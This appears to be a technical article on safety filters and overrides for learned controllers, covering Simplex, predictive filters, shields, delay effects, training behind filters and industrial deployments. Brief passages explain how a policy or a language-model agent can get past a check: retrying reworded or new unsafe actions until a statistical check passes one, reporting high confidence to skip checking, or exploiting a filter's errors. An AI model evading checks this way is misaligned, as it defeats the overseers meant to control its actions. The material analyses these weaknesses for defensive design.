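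For example, suppose a car is driving toward a wall, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s every second. Stopping from a speed of v then takes v²/10 metres. A car travelling at 12 m/s, 10 metres from the wall, hasn't hit anything, but it needs 14.4 metres to stop. So the set of states in which the car hasn't hit the wall is not invariant, but the set in which it is at least v²/10 metres away is, because full braking always keeps the car in that set. The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) treats invariance as central to safety because a violation can become unavoidable before it happens, as in the two-step counterexample.

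The proof goes one step at a time. If the car is in the set now, the override allows only actions that keep it there at the next step, and the same argument applies at every later step. This holds whether the policy's proposals come from a neural network, a random number generator or an adversary. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Nguyen et al., 2025) proves this for any sequence of policies that any reinforcement learning algorithm produces. It assumes that the system starts in the set, that its behaviour doesn't change over time, and that a perfect filter exists, which blocks every unsafe action and allows every safe one. The hard part is building a filter close to this.

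### The premises

| Premise | For the car | A way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The override knows the state | It measures distance and speed | Fog hides the wall |
| Its model is right, or covers the worst case | The brakes deliver at least 5 m/s² | A wet road allows only 3 m/s² |
| The actuator is strong enough | Full braking keeps the car in the set | The set includes speeds from which the car can't stop |
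| It intervenes in time | The brakes respond before the car leaves the set | The brakes respond half a second late |
| The limit captures the hazard | The wall is the only thing to hit | A cyclist crosses the road |

A failed premise can cause an accident even if the override works as designed. On the wet road, a car travelling at 10 m/s that starts braking 10 metres from the wall hits it at about 6 m/s. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) says a filter's guarantee is limited by its model, its assumptions about uncertainty and its safe set.

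The argument also requires every command to pass through the override. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that skips the check when the policy reports high confidence. A policy that always reports high confidence would then never be checked.

In *Soft-Minimum and Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety with Actuation Constraints*, Rabiee and Hoagg (2023) deal with weak actuators by starting from a backup controller, which for the car is full braking. Their safe set contains every state from which the backup controller reaches a known safe condition, such as standing still, within a fixed time and without breaking a limit. If that time is 2 seconds, the set includes a car doing 10 m/s at 10 metres from the wall but excludes any car doing 11 m/s, however far away, because stopping from that speed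 takes 2.2 seconds. Predicting over a longer time makes the set larger but takes more computing.

Uncertainty about the state can force a trade-off between a filter's safety and its usefulness. Suppose that in fog the sensors give the same readings whether the wall is 10 or 30 metres away. At 10 m/s, holding the speed for another second is safe at 30 metres but not at 10. Wan and colleagues' theorem implies that, for any filter, the chance of wrongly allowing this action at 10 metres and the chance of wrongly refusing it at 30 metres must add up to at least 1. A filter that allows it 1% of the time at 10 metres must refuse it at least 99% of the time at 30 metres. The filter can either allow only actions that are safe at both distances or hand over to the backup controller.

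### Three ways to build the override

The table compares three designs when the car is 20 metres from the wall at 10 m/s and the policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² for the next second. That would leave the car 9 metres from the wall at 12 m/s, too close to stop.

| Design | What it checks at every step | What it does here |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex architecture | Could the backup controller still recover after this action? | Switches to full braking |
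| Predictive safety filter | Does a complete safe plan begin with this action? | Holds the speed, with a plan to brake a second later |
| Shield over a finite model | Does a precomputed table allow this action in this state? | Blocks the acceleration and picks an allowed action, such as braking |

According to Crenshaw (2008), Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* describes Simplex, an architecture that switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. Its original purpose was to test new controllers and update control software safely on running systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

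The idea also works outside control. Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the example of a fast sorting program that nobody has managed to verify. A simple check shows whether its output is in order. If it isn't, or if the program takes too long, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead. A controller's command usually can't be tested for correctness this way, so Simplex checks whether the backup controller could still recover from the state the command would produce.

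Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a secondary controller can handle. The secondary controller uses control laws that the 747 had used for over 25 years. Sha lists three things engineers must verify: faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple controller, the simple controller always runs on time, and it works correctly despite those faults. An override that shares a computer with the policy must meet the same conditions.

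The main weakness of Simplex is that engineers can often certify only part of the region from which the backup controller could recover, so the system switches too early. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce this problem by certifying many small regions in advance for different conditions. At run time, the system combines the regions that apply to current conditions and chooses among several backup controllers. They used the method on a wheeled robot whose primary controller learned by imitating examples. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. *GURU* (2026) applies the Simplex pattern to a hierarchy of learned agents. A rules engine decides when a validated program, such as a detect-and-avoid algorithm, takes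 over.

**Predictive safety filters.** Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, proposed a filter that replans at every step. Each plan must stay within all the limits and end in a small set of states that a known controller can keep safe. The filter picks the plan that meets these conditions and whose first action is closest to the policy's proposal, then carries out only that action. For the car, the plan is to hold 10 m/s for one second and then brake for two, which stops it just short of the wall.

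If the filter finds no new full-length plan, it can follow the rest of its last one. That plan ends in the final safe set, where the known controller takes over. When the model is uncertain, the filter surrounds the planned path with a tube that widens with time and keeps the whole tube within the limits. The guarantee then holds with a chosen probability.

How far ahead the filter plans affects how much it interferes. If it planned only two seconds ahead, it would have to brake fully at once, because the car needs those two seconds to stop.

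The method depends heavily on its model. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that minor deviations from the model can make the filter fail. They add a second planning problem that steers the system back to where the original filter works. This problem always has a solution because it allows violations at a penalty. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) uses a neural network as the model. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, adds that a filter needs fresh estimates of the state and a fallback for when the optimisation fails.

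Planning at every step avoids computing a large safe set in advance. One way to compute such a set is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which finds the largest possible one by working backwards from the violations on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per variable, the grid has 10,000 points for the car's two variables and a trillion for a system with six.

If the system is linear and its limits are simple enough, engineers can compute the set with less computation. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues at Bosch, 2025) turned such a set into a barrier function for an electric motor drive. Each decision had to be made within 150 microseconds, and the filter took at most 28. With enough margin in the design, the filter also brings the system back if something pushes it out of the set.

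**Shields.** A shield uses a model with a finite number of states and a list of what each action can lead to. A computer works backwards from the bad states and marks every action that could eventually make one unavoidable. While the system runs, the shield only has to look up whether an action is marked. A finite model of the car must group similar states together, and the shield must block any action that is unsafe in any state of the group. If one group covers speeds from 10 to 11 m/s, and holding the speed is safe at 10 but not at 11, the shield blocks it for the whole group. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a shield computed on a finite model can remain sound on an infinite one, even when the probabilities in the model are uncertain.

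Classical shields block any action that carries even a tiny risk, which may leave the policy with few actions to choose from. A shield could allow some risk instead, but Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can keep the total risk within a set limit and also leave every safe policy unchanged. In their counterexample, a coin toss sends the system into one of two rooms, each with one action that is certain to cause an accident. If the acceptable risk is 50%, a policy that takes the bad action only in the first room is acceptable, but a policy that takes it in both is not. When the system is in the first room, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the second, so it can't distinguish the two policies.

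Heck and colleagues present shields that are safe but block some acceptable policies. The shields become less restrictive as they process more records of past actions, but they can need a very large number of records.

### How delay and bias affect a filter

Krstic's moving point shows exactly how late an override can act. The input is the point's speed, so dx/dt = u, and x must not go above zero. The policy pushes toward the limit at a constant rate u₀. The filter's measurement is θ seconds old:

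u = min{u₀, −k · x(t − θ)}

Without the delay, the limit holds however large k is. With it, the filter acts on where the point used to be.

Let y = −x be the distance to the limit. Once the filter has taken over, the distance changes at a rate of

dy/dt = −k · y(t − θ)

A distance that shrinks steadily has the form e^(−λt), and substituting this gives

kθ = λθ · e^(−λθ)

The right-hand side has a maximum of 1/e, about 0.368, at λθ = 1. If kθ is at most 1/e, a suitable λ exists. When the filter takes over, the distance is shrinking at a relative rate of at most λ, and the equation keeps the rate within that bound, so the point never reaches the limit. If kθ is larger than 1/e, every solution swings through zero and the point crosses the limit.

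The table uses a delay of 10 seconds and a push of 1 unit per second.

| k (per second) | Measured distance when the filter takes over | True distance at that moment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 | 40 | Limit holds |
| 0.0367 | 27.2 | 17.2 | Limit holds, just |
| 0.05 | 20 | 10 | Crosses by 0.8 units |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0 | Crosses by 5 units |

The delay therefore caps k at about 0.037 per second, so the filter has to start resisting when its reading is 27 units from the limit. By then the point is only 17 units away. A push twice as hard doubles both distances. Raising k to let the policy work closer to the limit would lose the guarantee, and with k above 0.157 per second the swings would never die out.

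The filter could remove the cap by using its own record of the last 10 seconds. Adding the movement it has commanded since the old measurement to that measurement gives the present position exactly, but only if the point moves as commanded.

Suppose the sensor also has a bias, and reads b units farther from the limit than the point really is. The filter's command is then −k · (x(t − θ) − b), which is zero when x equals b. The equation for the distance is the same as before, but measured from b instead of zero, so the point settles b units past the limit, whatever the value of k. Only a back-off of at least b prevents this violation. If the sensor errs by b in the other direction, the point settles b units short of the limit.

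Model errors, by contrast, can hold the point past the limit. If a disturbance missing from the model pushes the point toward the limit at 0.1 units per second, the point settles where the filter's correction cancels this drift, at x = 0.1/k. With k at 0.0367, that is 2.7 units past the limit. *Integrated Guidance and Control of a Mother-Child UAV-UGV System for Cooperative Missions* (2026) derives a similar bound for a filter that works in steps. The worst lasting violation is the prediction error per step divided by the fraction of the margin that the filter lets the system use in one step. A larger k would reduce the effect of model errors, but the delay rules it out.

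### A limit that holds while something else runs away

A filter can meet all the premises about measurement, modelling and timing and still wreck the system, because its limit covers only part of the state. *When are safety filters safe?* shows this with three variables:

dx₁/dt = x₂

dx₂/dt = u

dx₃/dt = 3x₁ + x₂ + a · x₃

The filter, which must keep x₁ from going below zero, is a high-select between the policy's command and −6x₁ − 5x₂. Without the filter, the policy in the example stabilizes all three variables, whether a is −1 or 1. With the filter, all three variables still settle when a is −1, but when a is 1, x₃ grows without bound even though x₁ stays above zero.

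The reason is in the third equation. The filter lets x₁ fall at a rate of at most 2x₁, so 3x₁ + x₂ is never negative. With a = 1, x₃ therefore grows at a rate of at least x₃ whenever it is positive. Starting from 1, it passes 22,000 within ten units of time, whatever the policy commands. To bring x₃ down, the policy would have to make x₁ fall faster than the filter allows. In the paper's simulation, the unfiltered policy never broke the limit on x₁. The filter intervened because x₁ was approaching the limit too quickly, and this made x₃ grow without bound in a run that would otherwise have been safe.

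A minimum-phase condition rules this out. For a linear system with one input, the variables that the limit doesn't cover must settle by themselves while the filter holds the limit. For a nonlinear system, it may be enough that the controller can steady them by moving further from the limit.

In another of the paper's simulations, a filter kept a pole on a moving cart within 60 degrees of upright, but the cart drifted away. The controller could push the cart and twist the pole, and the filter used the push to protect the pole, so the cart built up momentum. Adding a condition on the cart's position and speed to the filter solved the problem. The tank-level override had the same weakness when it starved a furnace of flow.

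The proofs assume that the inputs are unbounded. In a real plant, a second condition may require more than the actuators can deliver.

### Filters that are themselves learned

For many systems, nobody can write down the model or the safe set that these methods need, so researchers train the filter as well. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) first train several neural networks to predict how the system responds. Where the networks disagree, the prediction is probably unreliable. The researchers then train a filter, entirely inside this learned model, to avoid both failures and regions where the predictions are unreliable. As the policy collects more data, the reliable region grows and the filter interferes less.

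This filter is meant to avoid failure with high probability over a finite time. It protects the real system only as far as the learned model matches it, and Eisele and colleagues check the match by experiment.

A high probability of preventing failure may not be enough for a system that runs all day. Suppose a learned filter prevents failure in 99.9% of runs of 1,000 steps, and a machine takes ten steps a second. The machine completes 864 such runs a day. If the runs are independent, it has a 58% chance of at least one failure each day. Showing the 99.9% rate with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 test runs without a failure.

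A filter's test results also depend on the policy used in the test. A different policy visits different states, where the filter may be less accurate, so the policy's internals matter again. Wan and colleagues make this point about filters whose error rates are estimated from one policy's behaviour.

A policy can defeat a statistical check by retrying. Suppose the check wrongly passes 5% of unsafe actions, and the policy keeps proposing new unsafe actions until one passes. If the errors are independent, the chance that one gets through is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after fifty. This can happen even if the policy wasn't designed to defeat the check, because many planners propose several actions and use the first that passes.

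Wan and colleagues recommend certifying a whole set of actions at once instead of testing each proposal. A low-select already does this, since it certifies every command up to its bound U, and proposing more commands can't change U. If calculating the set involves no randomness, the chance of a violation is at most Γ + η, where Γ is the chance that the state estimate is ever wrong by more than its stated margin, and η is the remaining risk in the design, including the backup controller. This holds even if someone replaces the policy while the system is running.

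Engineers can also keep the exact calculation and use a neural network only to speed it up. Wabersich and colleagues offer such an approximation for systems with very little computing time, but their formal guarantee applies only to the exact calculation.

### Agents that use software tools

A language-model agent that edits files, runs commands and sends messages usually violates several of these premises. No instrument measures how close a command is to leaking a customer's data, so the override has no margin to monitor. The actions also have no natural order. A selector can reduce a pump speed from 80% to 40%, but there is no milder command between deleting a folder and doing nothing. Often no safe retreat is known, because stopping in the middle of a database update may leave the data in a worse state than finishing it, and nobody can recall a message that someone has read. An agent can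 also reword a blocked command and retry until a per-action check with a small error rate lets it through.

Engineers can supply some of the missing premises for particular hazards. A spending cap works like an ordinary override because the balance is measured, payments have an order, and refusing one is usually safe. A database that can undo a whole group of changes provides a retreat. A fixed list of harmless commands is a certified set that no number of retries can enlarge, provided the agent has no other route to the system. These measures don't cover hazards that depend on meaning, such as a misleading message to a customer. A second language model can judge such messages, but it is a learned filter whose error rate may change with every new agent, so it can't bound an arbitrary policy as a low-select on a pump can.

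## What happens when a policy is trained and run behind a safety filter?

A filter that keeps a policy within its limits might also make the policy worse. In reinforcement learning, a policy tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts toward those that earn more. Blocking some of those trials could keep it from finding the best way to run the process. A policy trained without a filter may keep proposing commands that the filter rejects, so that the system chatters along its limit. A theorem rules out the loss of performance, at least for an ideal filter. The repeated rejected commands are a real problem, but changes in training can reduce them.

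The effect on learning depends partly on how the filter changes an action. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski et al., 2022) distinguishes three methods. Suppose a pump may run at up to 40% speed and the policy proposes 60%. Action replacement substitutes a safe action, such as a backup controller's command to stop the pump. Action projection substitutes the closest safe speed, 40%. Action masking lets the policy choose only speeds up to 40%, so it cannot propose 60%. Projection is common when actions are continuous.

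### Why an ideal filter costs nothing in the long run

Oh and colleagues, who proved that training behind a perfect filter stays safe, treat the process and its filter as one new process, the filtered decision process. The policy can propose anything there, but every proposal has a safe effect. Besides safety, their theorem covers convergence and optimality:

- **Convergence:** An algorithm that is certain to converge on ordinary problems of this type also converges on the filtered one.
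- **Optimality:** The best policy for the filtered process, run through the same filter, earns as much as the best policy that never breaks a limit.

A learning algorithm that converges without the filter also converges with it, because the filter follows a fixed rule. The process and filter together form another process with fixed behaviour.

The optimality proof compares the actions that each policy can reach. Let Q(u) be the total reward that follows from executing action u. A perfect filter passes every safe action unchanged and turns every unsafe one into a safe one, so

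best Q(filter(u)) over all proposals u = best Q(u) over safe actions u

In the pump example, proposals from 0 to 100% produce speeds from 0 to 40%, which are exactly the safe speeds. The filtered and safe speeds also match at every later step, so the best total reward is the same with the filter as when choosing directly among safe speeds. A policy that falls slightly short of the best filtered reward therefore falls short of the best safe reward by the same amount.

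These two results need the same assumptions as the safety proof, plus bounded rewards. They don't guarantee fast learning. The convergence proofs they build on have further conditions, such as enough exploration, which large neural networks may not meet in practice.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated two-wheeled car from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of problems. In one task, the car had to reach a goal without hitting any of four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the other, it had to drive fast around a circle inside the wall. They compared two filters, both based on neural networks. One relied on a network's estimate of whether a state was safe. The other simulated up to 100 steps ahead to check that a learned backup controller could still bring the car to a stop.

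With the look-ahead filter, the car had no violations in either task across five training runs each. Filtering with the network's estimate alone allowed some violations, but fewer than either of two methods without a filter. One of those methods ended each trial at the first violation, and the other kept the expected number of violations within a budget. The filtered policies earned at least as much reward as both. On the circle, the policy with the look-ahead filter learned faster and reached a clearly higher final reward, probably because the filter kept many trials from ending at the wall.

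The count of zero applies only to the training of the driving policy. The filter's networks had already trained for two million steps, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 for the driving policy. The car could also reach a safe state easily, because it could stop almost anywhere. A reactor in the middle of a reaction may not have such an easily reached safe state.

### When the filter is over-cautious or wrong

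Suppose the reward is the pump's speed and the true limit is 40%. If the filter caps the speed at 35%, the best any policy can learn is 35%, which loses one-eighth of the possible reward. Back-off causes the same loss in an ordinary plant.

If the filter wrongly allows 45%, the policy will learn to run at 45% and break the limit all the time. A PID loop with a setpoint of 30% might never have reached the faulty region, but training tends to find an error in the filter if exploiting it earns more reward. A filter that has worked for years with a conventional controller may therefore need new tests before it is used with a learned policy.

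Oh and colleagues advise using the most permissive filter available. That is good advice when the filter is known to be correct, but making an approximate filter more permissive also increases the chance that it lets an unsafe action through.

### Why a policy keeps pushing against its limit

If the filter caps the pump at 40%, the pump runs at 40% whether the policy proposes 45, 60 or 100%, and the policy earns the same reward each time. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this "action aliasing" in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

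Aliasing can stop the policy from improving. Suppose the best speed is 30% and the policy currently proposes 60%. The filter corrects 59% and 61% to the same speed, so the reward doesn't change and the algorithm gets no signal to lower the proposal. The policy may stay at 60%, with the filter correcting it at every step. With several inputs, the policy can still improve along the limit but not away from it.

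During training, engineers can treat the filter as part of the process, so that the algorithm receives only proposals and their results. They can also treat it as the last layer of the policy, so that the algorithm calculates how a change in the proposal would change the executed action. For the pump, that calculation uses the slope of min(u, 40), which is exactly zero above 40%. When the filter is part of the process, a neural network has to learn that the reward is flat above 40%, and its errors may leave a slight slope that happens to help.

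Markgraf and colleagues prove that both arrangements have the same best achievable reward. For some algorithms that choose actions at random from a learned distribution, even the training updates are identical. For policies that always choose the same action in a given state, the results can differ, and in the paper's experiments aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy.

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for each correction:

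reward − w · (proposed action − executed action)²

where w is a positive weight. With w = 1, a proposal of 60% costs 400 points and a proposal of 59% costs 361, so the policy now has a reason to move back toward the limit. Once its proposals are below 40%, the penalty is zero and the ordinary reward can lead it to 30%. Markgraf and colleagues also devised a similar penalty for a filter inside the policy. With suitable remedies, that arrangement matched or outperformed the other in a range of tasks.

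### Adding the filter before or after training

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured how these choices affect a small drone. In simulation, the drone had to follow a figure-eight that extended slightly beyond its position limits, so following it perfectly would have broken them. The maximum score was 250. The researchers trained some policies without a filter and others behind a predictive safety filter, with a penalty on corrections and a safe starting point for every run.

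| Training | Score with filter | Score after removing filter | Training steps in violation | Abruptness of commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% | 16.4 |
| No filter, best penalty on violations | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% | 4.7 |
| Filter, correction penalty 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% | 9.4 |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% | 7.5 |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% | 3.8 |
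| Filter, correction penalty 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% | 3.0 |

Adding a filter after training lowered the plain policy's score by about 22 points, because the policy had learned to fly without one. It also flew jerkily, as it kept issuing commands that would have crossed the limits and the filter kept blocking them. Training behind the filter raised the score by up to 7%, but penalising violations during training gave most of that gain without a filter. The remaining difference of about four points is small compared with the variation of about 14 points between tests.

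The stronger case for training with the filter is its effect during training. Violations fell from most training steps to about one in 450, and the few that remained occurred because the researchers had deliberately softened the filter so that it always had a solution. No violations occurred in the final tests with the filter on. The fastest filtered policy also reached 80% of its final score in about one-seventh as many steps as the fastest unfiltered one. Each filtered step took about five times as long to compute, so the saving in steps matters most where trials are expensive, as on real equipment.

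The third column shows how much a policy can depend on its filter. With a correction penalty of 1, the policy had the best score, but without the filter its score dropped from 214.1 to 31.2. It had apparently learned to use the filter as part of its steering. With a penalty of 10, the average score was the same with or without the filter, though it varied much more without it. Even these policies broke some limits without the filter, so a high penalty does not replace it. A very high penalty also makes the policy too conservative, probably because random exploration near a limit incurs too large a penalty.

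This can make bypassing the filter for maintenance more dangerous than bypassing a PID override. A policy trained behind a filter may have adapted to it, unlike the flow controller in the tank example, which behaves the same with or without a level override. The plant should therefore switch to a conventional controller before anyone bypasses the filter.

On a real drone, the plain policy scored 263.5 out of a possible 375, the policy with a violation penalty scored 311.7, and the best filtered policy scored 316.1. The pattern is the same as in simulation, but each policy flew only five times. The filter also had no strict guarantee in these flights, because it allowed for model errors of up to 0.05 and the largest measured error was 0.13.

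### Robots that learn to work with their filter

In a game against an opponent, adding the filter late can hurt performance much more. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, September 2026), four-legged robots competed to reach a touchdown line. A robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. The researchers first trained a filter against a simulated adversary that tried to make the robot fail. They then trained the playing policy behind that filter and kept the same filter in the matches.

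They compared this with four methods that learned safety and play together, and with the same four methods with the filter added only for the matches. The table shows two of the four. Both robots attacked in the symmetric game, while in the other game one robot attacked and the other defended.

| Training method | Wins, symmetric | Safe games, symmetric | Wins, attack–defence | Safe games, attack–defence |
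|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the filter | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Ending each run at a violation | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| The same, filter added later | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Penalising violations | 52.8% | 75.9% | 51.4% | 68.9% |
| The same, filter added later | 53.5% | 89.2% | 41.6% | 76.6% |

In the symmetric game, adding the filter after training made the robots safer but hardly changed how often they won. In the attack–defence game, it cut one method's win rate by 22 percentage points without making that method safer. Wu and colleagues explain that policies trained without the filter kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter kept interrupting their play. Policies trained behind the filter learned to "cooperate with the filter" and avoid needless corrections. They learned this without any penalty on corrections, presumably because an interrupted robot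 tends to lose.

Wu and colleagues also extend the optimality theorem to two players. If both players have perfect filters and play their best strategies for the filtered game, neither can do better by switching to another safe strategy. The filter they used was a neural network, and even the best policy broke a limit in about one game in ten. They list guarantees for imperfect filters as an open problem.

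Against a human, the robot trained behind the filter reached the line in seven of ten attacks, compared with five for the best alternative. It held off the human in seven of ten defences, compared with six. Those differences are too small to mean much. The alternatives also played without a filter, so the effects of the training and the filter can't be separated in these trials.

### Windup in a policy with memory

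An idle PID controller winds up because its integral term keeps accumulating an error that its command can't correct. A learned policy with memory could develop a similar fault if its inputs don't include the action the system executed. This is an analogy, not an established result, but simple arithmetic shows how the fault could arise.

Suppose a policy moves the pump's speed in steps and keeps its own record of the current speed. The filter is holding the pump at 40%, and the policy adds 2 points at each step. After ten steps its record shows 60%, although the pump has stayed at 40%. If the process then needs a slower pump, the policy has to make ten reductions before the pump responds. If the policy instead receives the measured speed as input, it proposes 42% each time, and its first reduction takes effect.

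A policy can also draw false conclusions about the process. In the tank, a steady level means the inflow equals the pump's speed. If the policy uses its proposed speed of 60% when the filter actually ran the pump at 40%, it will infer an inflow of 60% instead of 40%. The filter still protects the level. But if the policy also controls a spare feed pump, it may leave that pump off because the inflow seems sufficient.

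The fix is to include the executed action in the policy's next input, which resembles external reset feedback. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) used this kind of arrangement on a simulated reactor in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*. Their policy receives the current feed rate and coolant temperature and outputs changes to them, so each new command starts from the actual values.

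External reset feedback corrects a known equation, so engineers can prove what it does. A neural network that is given the executed action can make the right inference only if it has learned to use that input, which requires training examples in which the filter changed the proposed action.

Designers must also choose whether the training data records the action the policy proposed or the one the filter executed. Suppose the policy proposed 60%, the filter executed 40% and the level stayed steady. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues explain that algorithms that learn only from their current policy's actions must store the 60%, while others can store the 40% and treat the filter as an expert to learn from. Storing 40% teaches the algorithm how the plant itself behaves. If it stores 60%, it learns how the plant behaves with this particular filter, and what it learned becomes false if someone later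 changes the filter.

### Simulated process plants

Safety requirements are stricter in chemical plants than in most research on safe reinforcement learning. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes statistical safety, which holds on average, from hard safety, which holds at every step. It also separates safety during training from safety in use. Process plants typically need hard safety in both phases, whereas standard constrained methods mainly offer statistical safety after training.

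A limit on the average violation can still allow a serious one. If a reactor may spend an average of 0.1 minutes per batch above its temperature limit, one batch in a hundred could spend ten minutes there. That might be acceptable if the temperature limit protects product quality, but not if it prevents a runaway reaction.

Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, note that most methods in practice handle constraints as penalties in the reward. They propose letting the policy choose the settings of a batch recipe and its PID controllers, such as the slope of a temperature ramp, instead of moving valves directly. The policy then makes far fewer decisions, and operators can read them. This design would also let a plant keep its existing selectors and anti-windup logic, because PID loops still produce the commands.

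Durkin and colleagues trained policies without trial and error on the plant, using records of a simulated polymer reactor run by conventional PI controllers, some well tuned and others badly tuned. A second neural network then adjusted each proposed action in the direction it predicted would reduce the error from the setpoints. On their scale, 0 is the worst recorded run and 100 is the best.

| Policy | Average score | With correction |
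|---|---|---|
| Imitates the recorded actions | 39.5 | 71.3 |
| Learns which recorded actions led to good results | 92.0 | 92.3 |

The correction greatly improved the weak policy but barely changed the strong one's average. During startup, it lowered the strong policy's average from 98.6 to 96.7 but raised its worst run from 72.7 to 81.1. The correcting network was built so that its predicted cost had a single lowest point for each state. It predicted costs less accurately than an ordinary network, but its corrections were steadier.

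Durkin and colleagues call this a safety layer, but it differs from the filters above and is closer to a way of improving control quality than to an override. The cost measures distance from the setpoints, not from a limit, and the correction acts at every step, whether or not danger is near. The reactor can run away at about 365 kelvin, and the method does not guarantee that it stays below that temperature.

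### Certifying one policy at a time

A plant without a trustworthy filter could instead test each policy before using it. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for deciding whether to deploy the policy, reject it, or abstain and run a conventional PID or predictive controller.

The procedure runs the policy in a simulator under sensor noise, delays and other stresses, concentrating on conditions where the policy is close to failing. A neural network uses the results to estimate the probability of failure under the conditions expected in service. The procedure then adds a margin based on how far the network underestimated the risk for 500 other policies. It deploys the policy only if the estimate plus the margin is at most 5%.

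Jang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated paper mill and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a public model of a chemical plant with 52 measurements and 12 manipulated variables. Of the policies it approved, 4.4% were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. It reached a definite decision for 88.6% of policies, compared with 79.8%. The unsafe share rose to 16.4% when the method could not abstain.

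A policy described as "safe" here may still fail in up to one scenario in twenty, and in the paper mill a failure partly reflects paper that is too heavy or too moist, which is mainly a quality problem. The formal guarantee is looser than the measured result. It limits the chance that a policy is both unsafe and approved to 10%, so if the procedure approved only one policy in five, half of the approved ones could be unsafe without violating it.

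The guarantee also assumes that the new policy comes from the same population as the 500 used for calibration. An engineer who trains fifty policies and submits only the best-looking one violates this assumption. The test data must be separate from the data used to build the procedure, and the simulator must match the plant. When operating conditions differed by 30% from those expected, the unsafe share rose from 4.4% to 19.4%, though regular recalibration brought it down to 9.2%.

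The fallback also needs its own safety case. In the same tests, 22.3% of ordinary PID controllers and 11.2% of robust predictive controllers counted as unsafe. The predictive controller used as the fallback had limits 15% tighter, which should help, but an abstention still doesn't put the plant in a state known to be safe.

A policy needs a new certificate each time it is retrained, whereas a valid filter covers every later version without another test. Certification can screen out policies that perform badly, and the filter can then enforce the limits on those that pass.

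## Have learned controllers been run under such layers, and what do the rules say?

Companies have run learned controllers on a distillation column in Japan, a gas plant in Saudi Arabia, and the cooling plants of two commercial sites and several Google data centres. At each site, the policy worked under conventional limits or safety functions. The developers report large savings but not how often these protections overrode the policies, so their reports are better evidence about the policies than about the protections.

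These sites are exceptions. Bloor and colleagues describe a persistent gap between success in simulation and use in industry, perhaps because many learning algorithms need more trials than are practical on a real plant.

| Site | What the policy sets | What stands over it | Time in control | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation column, Yokkaichi | Two valves | Interlocks, emergency shutdown, operators who can stop the policy | 35 days in early 2022, then from April 2022 | 40% less steam than under manual control |
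| Acid gas removal unit, Fadhili | The unit's core process | The existing control system's safety functions | Not given | 10–15% less steam and amine, about 5% less power |
| Two commercial cooling plants | 12 setpoints and on/off commands | 59 limits on actions, 24 on measurements, and the building system's own checks | Alternate days for three months at each site | 9% and 13% less energy than a rule-based controller |
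| Google data centres | Cooling equipment | Two sets of limit checks, automatic failover | About nine months by mid-2018 | About 30% less energy for cooling than before |

### Two valves on a distillation column

The column at Yokkaichi belonged to the chemical company JSR, whose synthetic rubber business is now ENEOS Materials. It separates butadiene, a raw material for rubber, from substances that boil at almost the same temperature. Two valves affect both the liquid level and the amount of waste heat the column can use in place of steam. PID loops and more advanced controllers couldn't cope with changes in the weather, so operators adjusted the valves by hand.

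Yokogawa, which supplied the plant's control system, trained the policy on a simulator built from the plant's design data (Yokogawa, 2022). The engineers then compared the policy's commands with past records and live measurements. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, operators also entered the commands themselves for a time. After that, the policy moved the valves directly for 35 days. The existing interlocks and emergency shutdown equipment stayed in service, and the two companies had planned what to do if the policy malfunctioned.

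The product met its specification throughout. The policy went back into service after a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa (2023) reports nearly a year of stable control with no problems observed, while outside temperatures varied by about 40°C. The operators say the level stays within 5% of its target. The 40% saving in steam is relative to earlier manual control, so it doesn't show that the policy would beat a better conventional controller.

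In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa described the policy as robust, saying that the same model could stay in use after engineers had modified the plant during a routine shutdown. But according to the later account, a new, more stable version began work in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the 35-day test. Unless Yokogawa was referring to a different shutdown, both the plant and the policy had changed, so test results for the first version would be weak evidence about the second.

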